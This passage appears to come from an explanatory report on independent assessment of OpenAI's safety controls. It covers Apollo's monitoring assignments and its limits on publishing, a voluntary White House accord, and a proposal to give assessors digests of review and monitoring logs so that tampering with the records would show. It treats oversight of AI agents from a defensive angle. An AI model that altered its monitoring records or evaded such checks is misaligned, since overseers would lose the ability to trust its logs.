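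These assignments cover the monitoring of agents and may cover the code, but none is specifically about how OpenAI reviews code changes, keeps old versions or controls its logs. An assessor might still examine these practices as part of its work. Apollo, for instance, will see flagged behaviour and records of interventions, and could ask whether anyone can alter the records.

There are also limits on what Apollo can publish. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can describe how a removal affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of chief executive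 Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

OpenAI links the assessments to the White House accord of September 2026, under which it says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Code review could count as such a control, but the accord is voluntary, and OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, so its requirement provides no evidence yet about these practices.

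Log custody would be the easiest of the three practices to open to outside assessors, because they would not need to take away any confidential material. OpenAI could regularly give each assessor a digest of its review and monitoring logs, and an assessor who returned a year later could check the logs against those digests.
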